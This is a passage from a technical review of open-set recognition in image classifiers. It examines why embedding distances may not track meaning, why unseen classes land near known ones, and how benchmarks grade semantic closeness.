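Each row of $B$ is the vector of one item and each row of $XA$ is the vector of one user. The product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages large values in $AB^\top$. Both terms depend only on the product $AB^\top$. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

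$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A D D^{-1} B^\top = AB^\top$$

so stretching the item vectors along some axes, and shrinking the user vectors to match, changes neither the predictions nor the training objective. But it does change the angles between items.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first entry of both vectors gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. Tripling the second entry instead gives a similarity of −0.8. A user with the vector (2, 1) has predicted scores of 3 and 1 for the original items. If the items' first entries are tripled, dividing the user's first entry by 3 gives (2/3, 1) and leaves both scores unchanged. Training therefore does not favor any of these versions. If the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes every item completely dissimilar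 to every other.

Whether the learned similarities are unique depends on the training objective. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, as $\lambda(\lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2)$, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not change the angles between vectors. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities match meaning well.

Their proof covers only linear models, but the last layer of a classifier has a similar freedom. A class's logit is $w \cdot z$, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

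$$(M^{-\top} w) \cdot (M z) = w \cdot z$$

so the same predictions are compatible with many different sets of distances. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) sets out a theorem that limits this freedom. If two networks make identical predictions and their classes are varied enough, their features differ only by an invertible linear transformation. As *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) explains, perfect training on unlimited data would therefore produce the same features every time, up to such a transformation. The theorem needs more classes than features, however. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, so some directions in its feature space do not affect the logits at all, and the predictions place no limit on them.

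In practice, training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours some scalings over others. The distances are then not random, but they partly reflect a technical choice unrelated to meaning. Measurements on language models show that cosine similarity can be biased in practice too. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that in BERT, an early language model, it underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements.

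*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies in the training, not the measure. If training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for CLIP and ArcFace, the axes can no longer be stretched freely, because stretching one would generally change some of the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. This answers the objection that the similarities are arbitrary, but uniquely determined similarities can still disagree with human judgement, as SigLIP's coarse score suggests.

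Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem in another way. If $M$ transforms every feature vector, the covariance matrix becomes $M \Sigma M^\top$ and the transformation cancels:

$$(Mz - M\mu)^\top (M \Sigma M^\top)^{-1} (Mz - M\mu) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that do not change under such transformations. Shrinking the covariance or scaling the vectors to length 1 removes this invariance. Yet Müller and Hein found that scaling the vectors after training improved detection in 41 of 44 networks, so a measure that is partly arbitrary in theory can still work well.

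### Tversky's objection

The psychologist Amos Tversky raised a deeper objection in 1977, arguing that no distance can represent human similarity. A distance is the same in both directions, but human judgements may not be. People might say that a toy dog is like a real dog more readily than that a real dog is like a toy. Tversky's alternative compares the sets of features $A$ and $B$ that two things have:

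$$s(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

The function $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose $f$ counts features. The toy and the dog share three features, the toy has one that the dog lacks, and the dog has four that the toy lacks. With $\theta = \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the similarity of the toy to the dog is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and that of the dog to the toy is 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5.

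Human judgements of similarity also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures showing a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When people also see a deer, they pick the canoe as the odd one out of the three, because the other two pictures contain animals. A model with fixed distances picked the dog, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles, and it would pick the dog whatever other pictures were shown.

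Robert Nosofsky's reply, in 1986, was to keep the geometry but let the context change the weight of each dimension. Born and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks. Their similarity between images $i$ and $j$ in the context of image $c$ is

$$s_{i,j|c} = \tilde x_i^\top A_c \, \tilde x_j$$

where $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are adjusted feature vectors of length 1 and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. In tests with three kinds of vision network, each with and without AligNet training, this improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored the context.

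The reply accounts for context but not direction, because $A_c$ is symmetric in $i$ and $j$. Odd-one-out tests cannot detect this problem because they don't measure whether $i$ is more like $j$ than $j$ is like $i$.

Both parts of the objection matter less for open-set recognition. A detector compares each new image with the known classes, so it needs to measure similarity in only one direction. Its context, the list of known classes, also stays the same for every image.

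### What a detector needs

A detector can work well without reproducing human similarity judgements, because it only needs to score known-class images as more familiar than unseen ones. The order of the unseen classes among themselves does not matter. A model can therefore score poorly on coarse triplets and still support good detection. A poor score becomes a problem when the model places an unseen class next to a known one. ViT-B, for example, places lizards next to plants, so a detector with only the plants as known classes might accept the lizards.

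Class-boundary triplets are closer to a detector's task, and the networks in the table scored 82% to 94% on them. But the images came from ImageNet, and ViT-L and ResNet-50 had learned during training to separate its classes. DINOv2's 90% is more encouraging because that network learned without labels.

A model could score perfectly on such triplets and still detect unseen classes poorly, because each triplet only compares the distances among its own three images, while a detector often applies one threshold to all classes. Suppose images of one known class lie 1 unit apart and an unseen class lies 2 units from them. Images of another, more varied known class lie 3 units apart, and a different unseen class lies 4 units from them. Every triplet made from two images of a known class and one of its unseen neighbour gives the correct odd one out. But a threshold high enough to accept the varied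 class, at 3, also accepts the unseen class at 2, and the AUROC is only 0.75.

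## Why do unseen classes land close to known ones?

Nearly all the scores described so far depend on an image only through its feature vector, so they can use only the differences between images that the vector contains. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$, and let $s$ be any score computed from it. If two images $x$ and $x'$ have the same feature vector, then

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(f(x)) = s(f(x'))$$

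and any threshold accepts both images or rejects both. This short proof covers Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, as well as logits and softmax probabilities.

If the feature vectors of dogs follow the same distribution as those of cats, a threshold that accepts 95% of cats will also accept 95% of dogs, whatever the distance measure. Even if only 40% of dog photographs have feature vectors distributed like those of cats, the same threshold will accept at least 38% of all dog photographs.

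### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which is the sum of $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to an image's correct label $y$. All of these images belong to known classes, so if dogs are not a known class, no photograph of a dog contributes to the loss. Two networks that produce the same outputs for the training images therefore have the same loss, even if one places dogs far from every known class and the other places them among the cats.

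Features for fur and wheels are enough to separate cats from trucks, but they don't separate dogs from cats, so a network that relies on them can place dogs near cats. A network can also confuse an unseen class with a known class that isn't semantically similar. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

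Networks also have to discard information. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph from 150,528 numbers to a feature vector of 2,048, and a cat should get the same label wherever it appears in the picture. An unseen class can land close to a known one when the discarded details are the ones that distinguish them.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. This is the extreme case, in which a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points on a plane and then gave it a grid of other points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from a region with no training data landed on top of one of the classes.

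Their main subject is deep kernel learning, which replaces a classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training data. The training objective for these models actually rewards collapse. It includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the training inputs. For two inputs with similarity $k$, and ignoring noise, the determinant is

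$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - k^2$$

This falls from 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5 to 0.19 when $k$ is 0.9, and reaches zero when the two feature vectors coincide. An ordinary softmax classifier has no such penalty, so its training allows unseen classes to collapse onto known ones but doesn't reward it.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' remedy is to constrain the network so that distances between feature vectors stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

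$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit prevents different images from having identical feature vectors, and the upper limit prevents small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and photographs of house numbers as outliers, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. Another had 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. The constraint may not explain the whole improvement, because the constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures.

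No continuous function can satisfy the remedy's lower limit for all possible images when the feature vector has fewer entries than the image (here 640 against 3,072), so the constraint can hold only approximately or for a restricted set of images. The constraint also applies to distance between pixels. Even if it held exactly, a dog's feature vector would differ from a cat's but could still be closer to it than another cat's is.

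### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated how much of an image a classifier can ignore. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as the image and determines the image exactly, but only 1,000 of those numbers serve as logits. The others have no influence on the label. They then combined two photographs, A and B:

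1. Run photograph A through the network and keep its 1,000 logits.
2. Run photograph B through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Put the two sets of numbers together and run the network backwards to produce a new image.

The new image looked like B but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as A. Any detector that relied on the logits would have treated it as A. The classifier was reasonably accurate, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting images until their logits nearly matched those of a different photograph.

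They trace the problem to the training objective. Let $z_s$ be the logits and $z_n$ the remaining numbers. The information that an image $x$ provides about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$$

Training increases the first part. Once the logits predict the labels of the training images, the second part is close to zero, and using more clues would not improve those predictions. If beaks are enough to identify every bird in the training data, training does not push the logits to depend on wings.

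More data of the same kind may not help. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The network was 100% accurate, but they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image were more vulnerable to this kind of manipulation than ordinary classifiers.

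These images are artificial, so the experiments show what a classifier can overlook, but not how often this causes unseen classes in natural photographs to land close to known ones.

### The familiarity hypothesis

According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, the maximum logit score works on natural photographs mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

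Suppose a network has features for a snout, pointed ears and fur, each with a weight of 1 in the dog logit. A clear photograph of a dog might activate each feature at a strength of 3, which gives the logit of 9 in the earlier example. The raccoon might activate them at 1, 2 and 1, which gives its logit of 4. Its ringed tail doesn't affect the logit, because the network has no feature for it.

If this hypothesis is right, unseen classes should have shorter feature vectors, because fewer features respond strongly to them. Vaze and colleagues found shorter vectors for unseen classes in a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The hypothesis's proponents trained another network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images from known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images from unseen classes about 6. The gap appeared at every threshold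 except the very lowest. On a plot of the feature vectors, the known classes formed six clusters, and the unseen classes were mostly in the middle.

A raccoon and a teapot could both end up in the middle of the feature space, close to each other, only because neither has many of the features the network learned. This would be a problem for the idea that distance follows meaning.

The counts don't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, the proponents used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object:

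1. Train a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, bicycles and trains. Leave out seven others, including cats, motorbikes and buses.
2. Blur the object in each known-class photograph, leave the background sharp, and measure how the activation of each feature changes.
3. For each known class, call a feature a presence feature if blurring lowers its average activation, and an absence feature if blurring raises it.
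4. Divide both groups according to whether the feature has a positive or negative weight in the logit for that class.
5. For each unseen-class photograph, take the class with the highest logit and measure how far each feature's contribution falls below its average for that class.

A feature's contribution to the logit is its activation multiplied by its weight. The table shows these contributions for the unseen-class photograph with the lowest maximum logit score.

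| Type of feature | Effect of blurring the object | Weight | Amount by which the logit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Activation falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Activation rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Activation falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Activation rises | Positive | 0.05 |

Positive presence features, the familiar signs of the class, account for 83% of the fall in the score. If the network responded to novelty itself, the new object would activate features that count against the class, and most of the fall would come from these negative presence features. Across all 857 unseen-class photographs, positive presence features accounted for almost all the variation in the score.

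Some photographs of unseen classes scored very high because they activated the familiar features more strongly than an average photograph of the known class does. Lang calls this kind of confident mistake the "familiarity trap" (*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, 2024).

The blurring test leaves the object's outline visible, so a feature that responds only to outlines would wrongly seem unrelated to the object.

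A detector that relies on familiar features should reject known objects when those features are hidden. In the PASCAL test, the AUROC was 0.671 (95% CI 0.642 to 0.700) when the known objects were sharp and 0.540 (95% CI 0.509 to 0.571) when they were blurred. The proponents expect the detector to make the opposite error with a photograph of a known dog and an unknown raccoon, accepting it because the dog supplies all the familiar features. They did not test this case, but they confirmed two other predictions, that the maximum logit score would beat Mahalanobis distance and that training on additional classes would improve detection.

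### Differences that the last layer suppresses

*COSTARR* proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit score misses unfamiliar features. For any one class, the last layer gives most features a weight near zero. Classification requires this, since a feature for wheels should have little effect on the logit for dogs. But if an unseen object strongly activates the wheel feature and also has some dog-like features, the small weight hides the evidence that it is not a dog.

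Suppose the weights for a class are (1, 1, 0), the mean feature vector of its training images is (4, 5, 1), and an unseen object has the feature vector (4, 4, 6). The logits are 9 for the mean and 8 for the object, so the two are hard to tell apart. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives (4, 5, 0) and (4, 4, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.79 because they include the third feature, where the two differ most.

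The method, also called COSTARR, needs no further training of the network. For a new image with the feature vector $F$:

1. Find the class $m$ with the highest logit, and multiply each feature by its weight for that class to get the products $H_m$.
2. Join $F$ and $H_m$ into one vector, and compute its cosine similarity to the mean of the same joined vectors for class $m$'s correctly classified training images.
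3. Rescale the similarity to run from 0 to 1.
4. Rescale the maximum logit to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest logits of correctly classified training images.
5. Multiply the two numbers, and reject the image if the result is too low.

*COSTARR* illustrates the effect with one ImageNet class and the unseen-class images that the network Hiera-H most confidently assigned to it. The known class had an average logit of 8.96 and an average COSTARR score of 0.65, while the unseen images averaged 8.14 and 0.37, respectively.

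The next table gives the AUROC with ImageNet's classes as known and NINCO's as unseen. NINCO's images were checked by hand to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes. PostMax divides the maximum logit by the magnitude of the feature vector.

| Network | Maximum logit | Top softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.817 | 0.863 |
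| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| ViT-H | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Hiera-H | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

COSTARR also had the highest accuracy for all five networks and all four outlier sets in a test that set the threshold in advance on separate images.

These results show that the method works, but they don't prove that small weights are the cause. Removing parts of the method is a better test. The figures below, also for NINCO, use a measure that combines correct labelling of known classes with rejection of unseen ones. The versions without the logit also use similarity to choose the label.

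| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of the products only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of the features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The ResNet-50 results fit the hypothesis, because the products alone do badly and the original features do well. For Hiera-H, the products alone provide nearly all the improvement, even though the small weights have already reduced them. Summing the products into a single logit seems to lose more information there than the small weights do, since an unusual pattern of products can still have a normal sum. Bendale and Boult compared patterns of logits in OpenMax for a similar reason.

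The two hypotheses are largely compatible, because the familiarity hypothesis describes what the maximum logit score responds to and the attenuation hypothesis explains why that score misses other evidence in the feature vector. They differ more on the feature vector itself. Under the familiarity hypothesis, unseen classes mostly produce weaker activations, while *COSTARR* finds strong activations in unexpected places. *COSTARR* also reports that published measurements of feature length conflict, and that some known classes have shorter feature vectors than unseen images while others have longer ones.

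Part of the disagreement may come from the number of known classes. The feature counts and the blurring experiment used networks with six or eight known classes, while *COSTARR* used networks with 1,000. A network trained on 1,000 classes may have learned a feature for ringed tails from lemurs, and a raccoon would activate it, which would be unexpected for a dog. COSTARR could therefore be detecting an unusual combination of familiar features. It cannot detect a difference that no feature registers, because both parts of its joined vector come from the same feature vector.

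### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misguided. They want to know whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data, but a distance-based detector measures whether the image's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so classifiers are unsure about them even though they belong to known classes. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6.

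Li and colleagues separate two sources of error in distance-based detectors. The first is that known and unseen classes can have indistinguishable features. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on feature vectors from both groups, which no real detector could do, and tested it on new images. With DINOv2's largest network and unseen classes chosen from the full ImageNet database, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

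The second reason is that an engineer can't tell in advance which features will distinguish unseen classes from known ones. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance using only a few directions of feature space, and used the unseen images to decide how many to keep. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points, but directions chosen for one outlier set made detection worse on others.

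In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, known-class inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unseen-class inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that measures distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.855. One that rejects high values reaches 0.921, the best possible. If the unseen class were centred on −2 instead, the first detector would still score 0.855, but the second would score 0.079. The known data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the detectors.

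Training a network with examples of an "other" class helps only if they resemble the unknown inputs the system will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

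No detector can be best for every unseen class, but a detector can still be useful. In the example, distance from 0 did fairly well whichever side the unseen class was on.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, supports much of the argument and adds a qualification. In one test, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 received images from CIFAR-10. A linear classifier trained on examples of both separated their feature vectors with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance reached only 0.635. The features contained the difference, but the distances did not reveal it. Balachandran also proves a general version of the one-dimensional example. If known and unseen inputs have the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their means differ by $\Delta$, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on $\Delta$ only through

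$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. A detector fitted only to known data can therefore take account of how far away an unseen class lies, but not of the direction in which it lies.

However, some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. Balachandran checked a benchmark of scanned documents in which memos were supposed to be an unseen class, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555. Memos were close to the known classes because the network had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.937. A check of 24 standard pairs of image datasets found no such mistake.

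## Does detection get harder as unseen classes get closer in meaning?

A detector's performance depends heavily on which unseen classes it is tested on, so several benchmarks sort these classes by their similarity to the known ones. Detection usually gets harder as that similarity rises. Most of these benchmarks mix similarity in meaning with similarity in appearance, so it is less clear which of the two causes the difficulty.

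### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from collections of birds, cars and aircraft, plus ImageNet. The bird photographs cover 200 species and come with labels for 312 visual attributes. For each species, Vaze and colleagues listed how often each attribute appears and scaled the list to length 1, which gives a vector $m$. They then scored each unseen species $u$ by its similarity to the closest known species:

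$$s(u) = \max_k \; m_u \cdot m_k$$

Suppose there are three attributes, the two known species have the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and an unseen species has (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its similarities to the known species are 0.96 and 0.48, and its score is the larger of these, 0.96. Vaze and colleagues ranked the 100 unseen species by this score and divided them into easy, medium and hard groups. They also tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the one that made the unseen species hardest.

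For cars, Vaze and colleagues compared class names, which give the make, model, type and year. An easy unseen car shares only its make with a known one, while a hard one may differ only in its year. For aircraft, an easy class comes from a manufacturer with no known classes, and a hard one can be as close to a known class as the Airbus A330-200 is to the A330-300. For ImageNet, the known classes are the usual 1,000, and the unseen ones come from a larger version of the database. For each unseen class, they added up the number of links in the concept tree to every known class, then used these totals to select 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes.

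The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit score with a ResNet-50. The hard column includes the medium classes.

| Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 birds | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.090 |
| 98 cars | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 | 0.118 |
| 50 aircraft | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.059 |

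The AUROC fell in all four collections. It fell by similar amounts, between 0.053 and 0.112, for ARPL, a method that scores images by their distance from learned points in feature space.

Vaze and colleagues also reported average precision for each of the three bird groups. This is the share of images flagged as unseen that really are unseen, averaged over different thresholds. It was 0.67 for easy birds, 0.58 for medium and 0.47 for hard. Guessing would give about 0.25.

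The number of unseen classes mattered much less. When Vaze and colleagues drew unseen ImageNet classes at random, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006. The same increase raises openness, the older measure of difficulty, from 18% to 59%.

### One to seven steps away

Lang and colleagues graded unseen classes more finely, using the biological family tree. Their benchmark, iNat2021-OSR, draws on 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. It has two versions, one with 745 known bird species and one with 1,501 known insect species. An unseen species' distance is the number of steps up the tree to the first group it shares with its closest known species.

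| Steps | Smallest group shared with a known species | Unseen species (birds known) | Unseen species (insects known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | None of these (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Lang and colleagues made a species two steps away from the training set by leaving out its whole genus but keeping another genus from the same family. They trained every network from scratch because 269 of ImageNet's classes are wild animals, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet might already have learned some of the "unseen" species.

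They compared three scores. The maximum logit score and the distance to the nearest training example work as before, with feature vectors scaled to length 1. Ensemble disagreement uses five networks trained from different random starting points. If $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average over the networks, the disagreement is

$$D = \sum_m \sum_k \bar p_k \log \frac{\bar p_k}{p_{m,k}}$$

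A high disagreement score between networks suggests an unseen class. Suppose two networks choose between two known classes. If one gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 1.02. If both give 0.5 to each class, the score is zero, although the average probabilities are the same. The score therefore does not measure uncertainty that all the networks share.

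At one step, the AUROC was as follows, with five networks for each score.

| Score | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.670 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.641 | 0.726 |

All three scores generally improved as the distance grew. Birds may be harder than insects here partly because the networks recognised known birds less accurately (67% compared with 83%). Vaze and colleagues found that detection tends to improve with accuracy on known classes, although *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that detection eventually declines as accuracy keeps rising.

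The confident mistakes of the familiarity trap cause the low scores at one step. Lang and colleagues show eight of the worst cases among birds. In all eight, the network predicted a known species from the same genus, and in five it gave that species a probability of at least 0.92. An untrained person would also struggle to tell the species apart. Lang and colleagues point out that similarity instead helps in transfer learning, where a network adapts to a new task more easily if the new classes resemble the old ones.

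### The best score changes with distance

The maximum logit score did best for species from close relatives out to about six steps away, while ensemble disagreement did best for the most distant species. The nearest-neighbour score was the worst of the three for both the closest and the most distant species.

This is probably because an unseen species in a known genus has many of the features that all five networks learned for its relatives. The networks then tend to agree on the same wrong label, which keeps disagreement low. The logit can still fall slightly because some familiar features are weaker or missing. The training images do little to determine which bird a mushroom should resemble, so networks with different starting points are more likely to give it different labels.

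The best settings for the nearest-neighbour score also depend on how closely the unseen species are related to the training species. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 helped with close relatives but hurt with the most distant species, possibly because vector length helps identify images with few familiar features. Using only the nearest training image worked best at every distance except seven steps. Tuning the score on plants and fungi would therefore give poor settings for detecting new birds.

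*Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change of ranking with moths. Its benchmark, Open-Insects, has known moths from three regions and three kinds of unseen species: other moths from the same region or nearby, moths from Australia, and animals that are not moths, mostly other insects. The table gives the AUROC for north-eastern North America, which has 2,497 known species.

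| Score | Local moths | Australian moths | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| Maximum logit | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.766 | 0.844 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.740 | 0.799 | 0.951 |

All four scores did worst on local moths, which belong to a known genus more often than Australian moths do. The top softmax probability was clearly the best score for both groups of moths. Nearest neighbours did best on other animals, but Mahalanobis distance did best on them in western Europe, and a score based on logits did best in Central America.

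In these results, the best score also depends on more than how close the unseen classes are to the known ones. The maximum logit score did better than nearest neighbours on close relatives in iNat2021-OSR and on local moths in Central America, but worse on local moths in the other two regions.

*TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, criticises tests of this kind for simulating novelty. Species held back from training are already known to science and often belong to well-studied groups, so they may be unlike real discoveries. Chen and colleagues partly answer this with photographs from an island in Panama, which include 59 moth species that DNA tests indicate are probably new to science. With thresholds set to flag 95% of the simulated local species, every method they tried flagged more than 94% of the 59.

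### Distant classes that are hard to detect

The trend in iNat2021-OSR reverses at the largest distance, where plants and fungi, seven steps away, were harder to detect than animals six steps away. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks had effectively seen them in training. CIFAR-100 has a similar case, in which forests and woodland animals look alike.

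Images with no meaning can also be hard to reject. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested how well the maximum logit score detected outliers. The AUROC was 0.833 for house numbers, 0.777 for the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 and 0.735 for random noise. If difficulty depended only on closeness in meaning, noise should have been the easiest to reject.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds a more extreme mismatch in CLIP's features. It examines four collections that researchers commonly use as distant outliers for ImageNet, covering wildlife, scenes and textures:

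1. Store the feature vectors of 25,000 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each class.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity between each new ImageNet photograph and the stored ones, and set a threshold that 95% of the new photographs pass.
3. Apply the same threshold to 5,000 images from each outlier collection.

Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the outliers passed, about the same share as for ImageNet's own photographs. So outliers that a benchmark labels "far" are not necessarily far away in feature space. Another method might still tell the collections apart, since this test uses only the single nearest neighbour. Sun and colleagues' version, with a different network and a thousand neighbours, rejected nearly half of the outliers from a similar set.

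### Do the grades measure meaning or looks?

The Semantic Shift Benchmark bases its bird grades on visible attributes, so its bird results show only that unseen birds are harder to detect when they look like known ones. Vaze and colleagues note that their aircraft hierarchy also follows visual similarity. They call the car grades the hardest to define, because the names may not always match how similar the cars look.

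ImageNet's grades are the only ones in the benchmark that come from a general taxonomy of concepts, and they produced the smallest fall in AUROC. That could mean that meaning matters less than looks, but the way the grades add up distances could also be responsible. The total for an unseen class $u$ is

$$D(u) = \sum_k d(u, k)$$

where $d(u, k)$ is the number of links to known class $k$. Suppose there are ten known classes. One unseen class is 2 links from one of them and 12 from the other nine, for a total of 2 + 108 = 110. Another is 6 links from all ten, for a total of 60. The first class counts as easier, although it has a close relative that a detector could mistake it for. Taking the smallest distance instead, as Lang and colleagues do, gives 2 and 6 and reverses the order.

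Adding up path lengths also magnifies the effect of WordNet's uneven depth. One extra level between an unseen class and its parent would add one link to the path to each of the 1,000 known classes, raising the total by 1,000. The class would then count as easier, even though its photographs would be the same. Lang and colleagues give this uneven depth as one reason for not using ImageNet.

Lang and colleagues' own taxonomy has the same seven ranks for every species, but it does not separate visual similarity from semantic similarity either. In a footnote, they say they assume that taxonomic distance correlates with visual dissimilarity. If it does, we cannot tell from their results whether visual or semantic similarity makes detection harder.

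Evidence from birds only partly supports the assumption. In *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, Sun (2026) trained a network to recognise more than 10,000 bird species and compared the last-layer weights of different species. The weights of two species were about 90 degrees apart on average, but only about 69 degrees apart within the same order or family. The network had received no information about orders or families.

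Sun also calculated a statistic called $K$ for 198 species with a detailed evolutionary tree. $K$ is 1 if related species are as similar as they would be had their traits drifted at random along the tree, and lower if they are less similar. It was 0.415, higher than in any of 999 random reshufflings of the species. But the highest reshuffled value was 0.363, so the overall match with ancestry was modest.

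The exceptions matter most for open-set recognition. Sun grouped the species by similarity and found 533 of them in branches dominated by a different order. The network placed tinamous, relatives of the ostrich, among pheasants and quails, and it grouped swifts with swallows. A system that knows only swifts or only swallows may find the other hard to reject because their shapes are similar, even though they are four steps apart in Lang and colleagues' terms, which should make rejection fairly easy.

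Training can also change how well features match a taxonomy. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a version of CLIP with extensive further training on species and their classification. The original CLIP's features mixed Darwin's warbler finches with his tree finches. After the further training, the two groups separated, and the arrangement of all the finches matched their evolutionary tree. This is weaker evidence than Sun's that the evolutionary tree is visible in photographs, because the training used taxonomic labels.

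### What counts as a new class?

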